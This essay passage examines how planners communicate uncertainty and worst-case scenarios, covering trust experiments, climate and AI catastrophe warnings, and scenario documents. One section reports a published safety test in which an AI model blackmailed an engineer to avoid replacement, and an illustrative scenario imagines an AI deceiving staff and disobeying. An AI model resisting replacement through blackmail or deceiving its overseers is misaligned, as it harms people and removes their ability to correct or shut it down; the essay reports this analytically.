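Planners sometimes leave out the uncertainty because they think it will make them look incompetent. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested that fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one of them, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure. Others also saw the range it might fall in, or a sentence saying that it could be somewhat higher or lower. Participants then scored their trust, with higher numbers meaning more of it:

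| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| The figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The figure and a numerical range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The figure and a verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The numerical range did not measurably reduce trust in the writers, and the small drop in trust in the number could have been due to chance. The vague sentence reduced trust in both the number and the writers. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled all four experiments, the range slightly lowered trust in the number but made almost no difference to trust in the writers.

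In October 2019, researchers repeated the test on the BBC News website. Visitors read that unemployment had risen to 3.9 per cent, and some versions of the article added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Among the 1,531 people who answered questions, those who saw the range noticed that the figure was less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

These were narrow ranges around facts about the present, whereas the British modellers' Omicron scenarios concerned the future and ran from 600 to 6,000 deaths a day. One of the online experiments used a range closer to that width. It gave the fall in unemployment as 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000, the top more than twelve times the bottom. Trust in the number held up when people saw both the central figure and the range, but fell by about half a point when they saw only the range, the format the Omicron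 modellers used. People did not think significantly worse of the civil servants responsible in either version.

Later research has mostly found the same. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 10,519 people using COVID-19 statistics, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. Giving a range with a statistic slightly reduced trust in the number and had no effect on trust in its source, so the earlier result is less likely to apply only to dull subjects such as unemployment.

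Readers' existing opinions may affect how they react to stated uncertainty. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, ran two experiments, with 600 and 1,001 people. They expected that people who already agreed with some evidence would trust it and its source less when told the evidence was uncertain. If so, planners who admit uncertainty would lose some trust among their own supporters. In van der Bles's experiment on migration figures, by contrast, people who welcomed immigration and people who opposed it reacted the same way to stated uncertainty. The two results can both be true, because a person's general attitude to immigration does not determine whether a particular figure confirms what they think.

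These researchers measured how much admitting uncertainty reduced trust at the time of publication. None of them tested what happened later if the true value turned out to be outside the range or at its edge. For a planner whose worst case does not happen, the benefit of having admitted uncertainty would come months or years after publication.

### Deadlines for climate catastrophe

Some forecasters name a date for disaster, and the date passes without one. Rode and Fischbeck (2021) examined a set of climate catastrophe forecasts in *Apocalypse now?* and pointed out that such forecasts have no history of success and that people observe them only when they fail.

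Nobody would be left to record a correct forecast of human extinction, so even an excellent forecaster's visible record would consist entirely of failures. This is less true of climate disasters, because people would survive the collapse of an ice sheet or a harvest and could credit whoever had foreseen it. A long list of failed climate deadlines therefore does count against the people who set them.

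Rode and Fischbeck also found that forecasts mentioning uncertainty were less visible online, and that scientists mentioned it far more often than other people did. The researchers suggest that journalists who seem to prefer non-scientists may be avoiding uncertainty. If so, the public would mostly see the forecasts with the fewest caveats, and would judge climate science by people who were not climate scientists.

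This study examined what people publish and what spreads, but it did not measure how anyone's trust changed when a deadline passed. Rode and Fischbeck argue that scientists who try to present a united front may make the danger seem more serious but themselves less credible. That is plausible, but it would take an experiment to confirm.

### Warnings about AI

Critics often say that AI catastrophe scenarios distract the public from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments during 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

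The catastrophic headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In one experiment people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline significant result, but in the next they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily have been chance. People thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

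This is good evidence against the simple version of the complaint, that readers who worry about extinction stop worrying about bias. It is weaker evidence about what happens in a legislature with time for one AI bill, or a newspaper with room for one AI story. Reading five headlines once is also much less exposure than several years of news coverage.

A live event moved opinion too. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and answered a moderator's counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction, or to something similarly permanent, rose from 50 to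 70 per cent. That rise looks large partly because people had to choose between broad bands. The average rose by only about six points, from 50.5 to 56.9.

Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, the comparison leaves out half of the roughly 180 people there, and there was no control group. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk. Despite these limits, the survey shows that a worst case can persuade an audience the same night.

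Neither study measured what people thought of the person warning them. A third, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (November 2026), measured trust in chatbots, the subject of its warning. It reported an experiment with 500 people on using chatbots for health information. Those who received a structured explanation of the risks rated their trust in chatbots at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for those who did not, so the warning worked as intended. What matters for scenario writers is whether people would trust the source of such a warning less if the chatbots then gave good advice for a year, which none of the three studies tested.

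### One trial instead of twenty

Tornado warnings are a poor model for warnings of catastrophe because they are frequent enough that a resident could in principle learn how reliable they are. Out of twenty warnings, about fifteen will be false alarms if the ratio is 74 per cent and ten if it is 50 per cent, so someone who kept count would have a fair idea which was closer. But most people will live through very few scenarios as severe as the ones in this history, and a single false alarm is unsurprising at either rate.

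About a quarter of tornado warnings are followed by a tornado, which reminds people why the sirens exist. A team that plans for a pandemic worse than COVID-19, or for an AI that escapes human control, may never see its scenario happen. Tornado warnings also have no political opponents and don't cost the public billions of pounds. They expire within the hour, while a scenario can stay in circulation for years after its author has revised it.

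The ordinary false-alarm effect depends on repeated warnings, and most planners publish only one famous scenario, so it may barely have time to develop. But people may not judge each planner separately. Someone who remembers the millennium bug, swine flu and RCP8.5 as three times "the experts" were wrong has experienced a short run of false alarms, even though the three came from different professions and only some of the people involved had made a forecast. Researchers could easily test this by reminding people of one failed warning and measuring their trust in an unrelated one, and the result would be more useful to planners than another study of warning sirens.

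The result from the weather research that probably applies best to worst-case exercises is the mismatch between actual and perceived false alarms. If people who hear sirens every spring can't say how often they are false, the public is unlikely to remember accurately how rare scenarios from the headlines turned out. Its impression will depend more on who explains what happened afterwards, and after the swine flu pandemic the WHO's critics did so before the WHO.

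### Distrust and inaction

A false alarm can reduce both people's trust in a planner and their willingness to act on the next warning. Researchers who measure one of these effects often write as though they had measured both, but the two were only loosely connected in Trainor and colleagues' data. People in counties where a larger share of warnings were false alarms trusted their local forecasters a little less, but that share accounted for only about 1.5 per cent of the differences in trust. Trust did not predict who took precautions once the researchers had allowed for other factors.

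People can sensibly ignore a warning from someone they trust. Suppose a tornado that touches down in the warned area has a 1 per cent chance of hitting a particular house. If half of all warnings are false alarms, each warning means a chance of

0.50 × 0.01 = 0.005

or 1 in 200. If nine in ten are false alarms, the chance is 1 in 1,000. A resident of the second county has five times less reason to go down to the basement, even if the forecasters are honest and as skilled as anyone could be. Some of what researchers call the cry-wolf effect may be people responding reasonably to a weaker signal, without necessarily being able to say what the false-alarm ratio is.

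Conversely, a person who thinks officials exaggerate may still keep a torch and some tinned food in the cupboard because they cost very little. Whether someone acts depends on the cost of the precaution and on whether they have already decided what to do, which would explain why family emergency plans mattered so much in the tornado interviews.

Planners need different remedies for a loss of trust and a loss of willingness to act. If people have stopped believing that an agency is honest, it has to show how it reached its numbers, because better forecasts won't restore trust quickly. If people believe the agency but no longer act, it can make the warning more specific or the precaution less burdensome. A poll that asked only about trust would have missed most of the difference in sheltering that Trainor and colleagues found between counties.

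## Presenting a catastrophic AI scenario

Nobody seems to have tested two versions of an AI catastrophe scenario, say with and without a year in the title, to see which one readers more often mistake for a forecast. Scenario writers have to rely on a few experiments about other topics, on advice and on other people's mishaps. The fullest advice is a list of 25 guidelines in Sandman's column on worst cases. Two incidents involving AI, in 2025 and 2026, show that a correct label may achieve little.

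### The memo from June 2028

On Sunday 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, a small American investment research firm, published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, a fictional memo to investors dated June 2028. In the memo, AI agents replace office workers, who then spend less. Companies that sell to those workers lose revenue and cut costs by buying more AI. By June 2028, unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and American share prices have fallen 38 per cent from their peak. The preface describes the memo as "a scenario, not a prediction", but the text is full of invented Bloomberg headlines about real companies such as Mastercard.

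On Monday the Dow Jones index fell by 821.9 points, or 1.7 per cent, and the broader S&P 500 fell by 1 per cent. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* blamed the memo for a sharp fall in technology shares. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) blamed both the memo and uncertainty over tariffs. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip caused partly by self-published fiction.

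Investors had other reasons to sell that day. The Supreme Court had just struck down most of President Trump's tariffs, and he had imposed new ones. IBM's shares fell by 13 per cent after Anthropic announced new features for its programming tool, according to Oninvest's *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties* (2026). This had a large effect on the Dow, which gives the most weight to companies with high share prices, such as IBM. The memo probably contributed to the market's fall, but nobody can say how much.

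Even if the memo caused the whole fall, investors need not have mistaken it for a forecast. Suppose they thought the crash it described would cost them 30 per cent. A 1 per cent fall in prices is what would follow if the memo had raised their estimate of that crash's probability by

0.01 ÷ 0.30 = 0.033

or about three percentage points. A scenario can reasonably have that effect on someone who had never considered the possibility.

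In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman compared the episode with the 1938 radio play of *The War of the Worlds*, which frightened some listeners despite occasional reminders that it was drama. He thought both audiences were already nervous, in 1938 about the Depression and the approach of war, and in 2026 about tariffs and a possible attack on Iran. Media historians have argued that newspapers exaggerated the 1938 panic, so it may better illustrate how reports of a public reaction can outgrow the reaction itself.

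Some critics treated the memo as a forecast despite its label. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, called it "financial fiction" but also wrote that Citrini "predicts a bloodbath in private credit". He was reporting on a rebuttal by Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities, who pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers had risen by 11 per cent in a year. That is weak evidence against a scenario in which such advertisements collapse only at the end of 2026.

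Flight's other objections were fair ones to raise against a scenario, because they concerned whether its assumptions were consistent. If AI makes goods cheaper, people can afford more of them, and the owners of AI companies will spend or invest their profits. Total demand collapses only if the owners do neither. Krugman made a similar argument, and thought AI could cause a recession only if the people and firms it harmed were deeply in debt.

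Gamblers then turned the scenario into a forecast. According to Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?*, people can bet on whether at least three of five conditions, such as unemployment above 10 per cent, will be met before July 2028. The scenario's authors could have published a list of conditions themselves, with their own probabilities.

Sandman advises keeping severity and likelihood close together, so that an author never writes "awful" without "unlikely". Citrini gave no likelihood and put its label in a preface, so the label would be lost when someone copied a paragraph or an invented headline. Authors could instead repeat the label on each chart, headline and date that a reader might copy. Nobody seems to have tested whether that helps, but it would take little effort.

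### A company test reported as an incident

In May 2025 Anthropic published a safety report on a new AI model, Claude Opus 4. In one test the model worked as an assistant at an invented company. It read emails implying that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84 per cent of runs. Anthropic said it had designed the test to leave the model a choice between blackmail and accepting replacement. With more options, the model strongly preferred ethical ones, such as pleading with managers.

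TechCrunch's headline was that the model "turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline", and the BBC's was similar. Both articles explained that this had happened in testing, but someone who saw only a headline could easily believe that an AI had blackmailed a real engineer. In June Anthropic reported that models from other companies had behaved similarly in tests like these, and that it knew of no such case in real use.

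The model resorted to blackmail in 84 per cent of tests in which it was cornered, but the test could not show how often a real assistant would be cornered. If that ever happened to one assistant in 100,000, the chance of any given assistant blackmailing someone would be less than 1 in 100,000, even at the 84 per cent rate. The result was still worth publishing, because a model that blackmails people when cornered is dangerous if companies give it access to their email.

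Sandman advises organisations to open their planning files and to discuss in public any disaster they have taken seriously in private. Anthropic did roughly that and faced the resulting headlines. It could have made them less likely by mentioning the invented company in the same sentence as the number. A journalist can still cut half a sentence, but that takes more effort than ignoring a caveat on another page.

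### The year in the title

The title *AI 2027* led some readers to think that its authors were sure of the year. When the same group, the AI Futures Project, published its next large scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026, it called the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction" in the announcement, *AI 2040*. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act together to delay it until 2040. Scott Alexander made the same point in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), where he called the plan a wish list.

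The title "Plan A" shows that the document is a proposal, though a journalist may drop those words and keep the year. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has the word "scenarios" beside the year, and the trade site Global Government Forum kept that word in its headline, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). The Citrini memo became known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", which sounds like the name of something that has already happened. Three titles, on documents that differ in many other ways, can't prove a rule, but they suggest that an author who wants a year in the title should put the document's purpose next to it.

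### One future or several

The inquiry into Britain's handling of COVID-19 told governments to plan for several scenarios instead of one. Two reports on AI already do this. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, describes four scenarios that range from stalled to accelerated progress. *The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five, from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion, and gives them several possible endings.

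Britain's set is the most explicit about its method. For the first version, made in 2023, officials picked five uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate, and defined two extreme outcomes for each. That gave

2^5 = 32

combinations. They discarded the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the updated set, has six uncertainties and again five scenarios. In "Slow Burn", progress slows and AI causes less disruption than people expected. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030, and misaligned systems pose severe risks.

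A single detailed story can expose gaps in a policy that a set of five sketches might miss. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing a policy by writing a plausible story in which it succeeds. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether each government or company in the story has any reason to behave differently. When the group wrote a story in which the United States and China agreed to pause AI development, it realised that neither country yet had the technology to check that the other was complying. It added an earlier crash programme to build that technology, and changed its view of what governments should do now.

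The group finds its tabletop exercises useful because each player follows the incentives of an assigned role, though the players' choices are poor evidence of how likely an outcome is.

The group admits that a story can mislead its author. People tend to think an event more likely once they have imagined it in detail, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. A writer may also anchor on one future, or grow more confident while skipping the confusing parts. The group recommends writing many stories with different starting points and preferring policies that would work in most of them. That is good advice for planners, but it may not help the public much, since journalists picked out the most alarming of a set of Omicron scenarios.

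The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* includes the findings of a public engagement exercise that officials commissioned on how the public saw the British government's first set of scenarios. Few scenario writers seem to have attempted this. The natural next step would be to show people different versions.

### Probabilities and conditions

The British authors described their scenarios as "not predictions" and left estimates of likelihood out of scope. They argued that some uncertainty about AI is too deep for anyone to resolve by calculating probabilities. They still made forecasts in the same document, for instance that AI capabilities will continue to increase and that AI will probably work more autonomously by 2030. A policy team can learn from these forecasts that progress will continue, but not whether to devote a fifth of its effort to Take-Off or nearly all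 of it.

Others do estimate likelihoods. In November the AI Futures Project forecast a 35 to 65 per cent chance of AGI before 2028, which is roughly the level of AI that Take-Off describes for 2030. A department that treated the five official scenarios as equally likely would in effect give Take-Off a 20 per cent chance by 2030. The forecasters may well be wrong, but when officials leave out likelihoods, each department has to make its own guess.

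The British scenarios also assume no new policy from the British government, so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes. RCP8.5 likewise assumed no policy, and many people later read it as the expected future. The British scenarios state their assumption several times, which is sensible, but if Britain acts and the harm stays small, critics will probably call them wrong anyway.

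The AI Futures Project gave a probability for its own recommendation, which is rare. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised a podcast interview about *Plan A*, its authors put the chance that something like it happens at 5 to 20 per cent. Even then Kokotajlo saw roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. The chance that the world both adopts such a plan and avoids total catastrophe is therefore between

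0.05 × 0.85 = 0.04 and 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.17

or 4 to 17 per cent. Someone who read only the title could easily assume that the authors expected it to happen.

One reader of the announcement replied that the plan also rests on unstated political assumptions. By 2028, political leaders would have to see AI and rivalry with China as one problem, and the American government would have to leave the AI companies privately owned. Listing the most important assumptions would let critics dispute them one at a time.

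### One claim written three ways

Read literally, the sentence "Superintelligent AI will wipe out humanity by 2035" is a forecast made with complete certainty. Few people who fear that outcome are so certain of it, and an author could mean at least three different things by the sentence. The numbers below are invented.

| Kind of statement | Wording | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "We put the chance that AI kills most people before 2036 at 9 per cent, and will publish a new estimate every January." | The record of many such forecasts, including earlier and smaller ones |
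| Conditional projection | "If companies keep automating AI research, governments do not limit them and nobody finds a reliable way to check an AI's goals, we calculate a 20 per cent chance of that outcome before 2036." | Errors in the calculation, or events in a world where all three conditions held |
| Planning scenario | "For this exercise, assume that in March 2031 a company finds that its AI has deceived its staff for months and no longer obeys them. We think this has about a 1 in 50 chance of happening by 2036, and chose it to test who can order a shutdown." | Evidence that it could not happen, or that it tests nothing useful |

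The forecast and the projection have to agree with each other. If the author thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that all three conditions hold, and a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe if they don't, the overall forecast is

(0.40 × 0.20) + (0.60 × 0.02) = 0.092

or about 9 per cent. An author who publishes only the 20 per cent will probably find it quoted as the forecast, at more than twice the true figure.

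If 2035 passes without a catastrophe, people will learn very little about whether a 9 per cent forecast was sound, and if the catastrophe happens, there might be nobody left to assess the forecast. The forecaster should therefore also give probabilities for earlier events that people can check, such as a 60 per cent chance that AI will do most of the research at one leading company by the end of 2028. The planning scenario, by contrast, succeeds if ministers discover from it that nobody has the authority to order a shutdown, even if no AI ever disobeys anyone.

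### Who issues the warning

Sandman argues that audiences judge the same exaggeration differently depending on who makes it. People know that campaigners overstate risks but mostly forgive them because they find the warnings useful. They are much harder on a company that plays a risk down. An AI company that warns of catastrophe fits neither role easily, because it is warning people about its own product.

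CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reported in September that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 147 points after AI executives asked for slower development, a smaller fall than in February. Investors also had a reason to react that they did not have with the Citrini memo, because executives who call for a slowdown may slow their own companies.

Independent groups have a different difficulty. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog complained that ordinary people cannot tell whose endorsement to trust, and noted that commentators disagreed even on whether *AI 2027* should have gone to a journal for peer review. One of the scenario's authors replied that prestige was not his comparative advantage, and that famous scientists were already making the case. The reader added that being right is not enough, since some people who foresaw the 2008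 financial crash were on television for a while, then lost their audience once viewers decided they were cranks.

Governments can lend a scenario authority, but they publish slowly and have policies to protect. Sandman advises any host to bring critics in before reaching conclusions and to credit them publicly for what they change. The experimental finding that criticism does the most harm when it comes from an expected ally gives this advice some indirect support. Nobody seems to have tested whether people respond differently to the same AI scenario when it carries the name of a ministry, a company or a campaign group, though the experiment would be fairly cheap.

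### Revision, scoring and standing down

The first British set of AI scenarios appeared in April 2025, about two years after officials had made it. Such scenarios go out of date quickly. The Government Office for Science reports that by February 2026 AI systems could complete about half of software tasks that would take a person 12 hours, compared with tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2024. The office replaced its set in June 2026 and gave no date for the next one.

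The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts several times a year. When Lifland and colleagues updated their model in August, they said they no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone, because nobody knew how long a task AI would have to handle before it could replace programmers. They added two methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar dates. A reader had earlier suggested tracking the group's changing forecast on its front page. If people expect a revision every quarter, they may be less likely to read one as a retreat, though that is a guess.

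The group also scores its past predictions in public. Official bodies could do something similar even without making forecasts. The British authors rate each of their six uncertainties on a scale from 1 to 5, so officials could publish each year where they think the world stands on all six. Readers would learn which scenario was closest to actual events, without anyone having to claim that the government had predicted it.

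Few authors plan how they would announce that a danger has receded, a problem the World Health Organization ran into after swine flu. Sandman recommends telling people in advance about a "ladder" of warning signs. For bird flu, the signs were a bird infecting a person, then spread between people, then efficient spread between people. When a new sign appears, officials should tell people what has happened, what would worry officials more, and that the worst may still not happen.

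An author writing about AI could publish a similar ladder and say what would move the warning up or down it. The warning might fall if independent testers found a reliable way to check an AI system's goals, and rise if a company found its own AI sabotaging safety work. A year without a catastrophe would be a poor reason to lower the warning, because it gives some reassurance about the systems that existed that year but much less about the more capable ones that will replace them.

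### The case against hedging

Someone who believes a catastrophe is coming may think that labels, ranges and conditions give busy people an excuse to ignore it. Sandman gives good examples of warnings that failed because they were too mild. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, officials feared, wrongly, that a hydrogen bubble might explode and cause a meltdown. They described this risk to reporters in such technical language that the reporters thought they were denying it. In 2004 health agencies warned that the genes of bird flu might "reassort" and lead to a pandemic, but seldom said plainly that millions of people could die.

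Sandman also argues that people forgive false alarms more readily than missed warnings, much as they put up with a smoke alarm that sometimes goes off for burnt toast. Suppose a false alarm costs an author one unit of credibility and a missed disaster costs twenty. If the disaster has a 10 per cent chance, warning costs

0.9 × 1 = 0.9

units on average, and staying silent costs

0.1 × 20 = 2.

On these numbers, an author should warn about anything more likely than 1 in 21. Britain's delay in February 2020 supports the general point, because officials did more harm by underreacting to their worst case than they would have done by taking it too seriously for a month.

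The smoke alarm comparison fits AI less well. A false alarm over burnt toast takes a minute of a household's time, while a long pause in AI development could cost companies hundreds of billions of dollars and delay useful medicines. Sandman accepts that people are less forgiving when acting on a warning was expensive or when they think the author misled them. The calculation also gives a reason to warn about a 10 per cent risk, but not to call it a 90 per cent risk.

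Sandman's compromise is to describe how bad the worst case would be as vividly as one likes, while being honest about its probability. He cites the damage to the reputation of the Club of Rome, the group behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, when its "doomsday predictions" did not come true. The example is awkward because *The Limits to Growth* calculated what would happen over the following century if existing trends continued. Sandman, who advises others on how to avoid such misreadings, remembered this conditional projection as a failed forecast.

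The compromise also assumes that the worst case is unlikely, which some AI forecasters do not believe. If an author thinks a catastrophe has a 60 per cent chance and writes 20 per cent to sound moderate, the lower figure is as misleading as an exaggeration. A common way of scoring forecasts, the Brier score, makes the cost visible. It squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. If the author's real belief is correct, the average score for writing 60 per cent is

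(0.6 × 0.4²) + (0.4 × 0.6²) = 0.24

and for writing 20 per cent it is

(0.6 × 0.8²) + (0.4 × 0.2²) = 0.40.

Critics accuse people who publish such warnings either of panicking or of not believing their own forecasts. One commenter told the author who had replied about prestige that he could not really believe his forecast, since someone who did would be forming a campaign group instead of writing a blog. The author answered that he was in a "double bind", because other people were accusing him of panicking. The commenter advised him to be clearer about how urgent the danger was, whether the urgency was high or low.

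That advice is compatible with most of what Sandman recommends. A stated probability tells readers what the author thinks, whether it is low and qualifies the warning or high and raises alarm. Vague words such as "could" and "may" protect an author from being proved wrong, but they also hide a belief that the danger is likely. An author who thinks catastrophe is more likely than not should say so with a number and a date, and accept that a decade without catastrophe would be strong evidence against the forecast.
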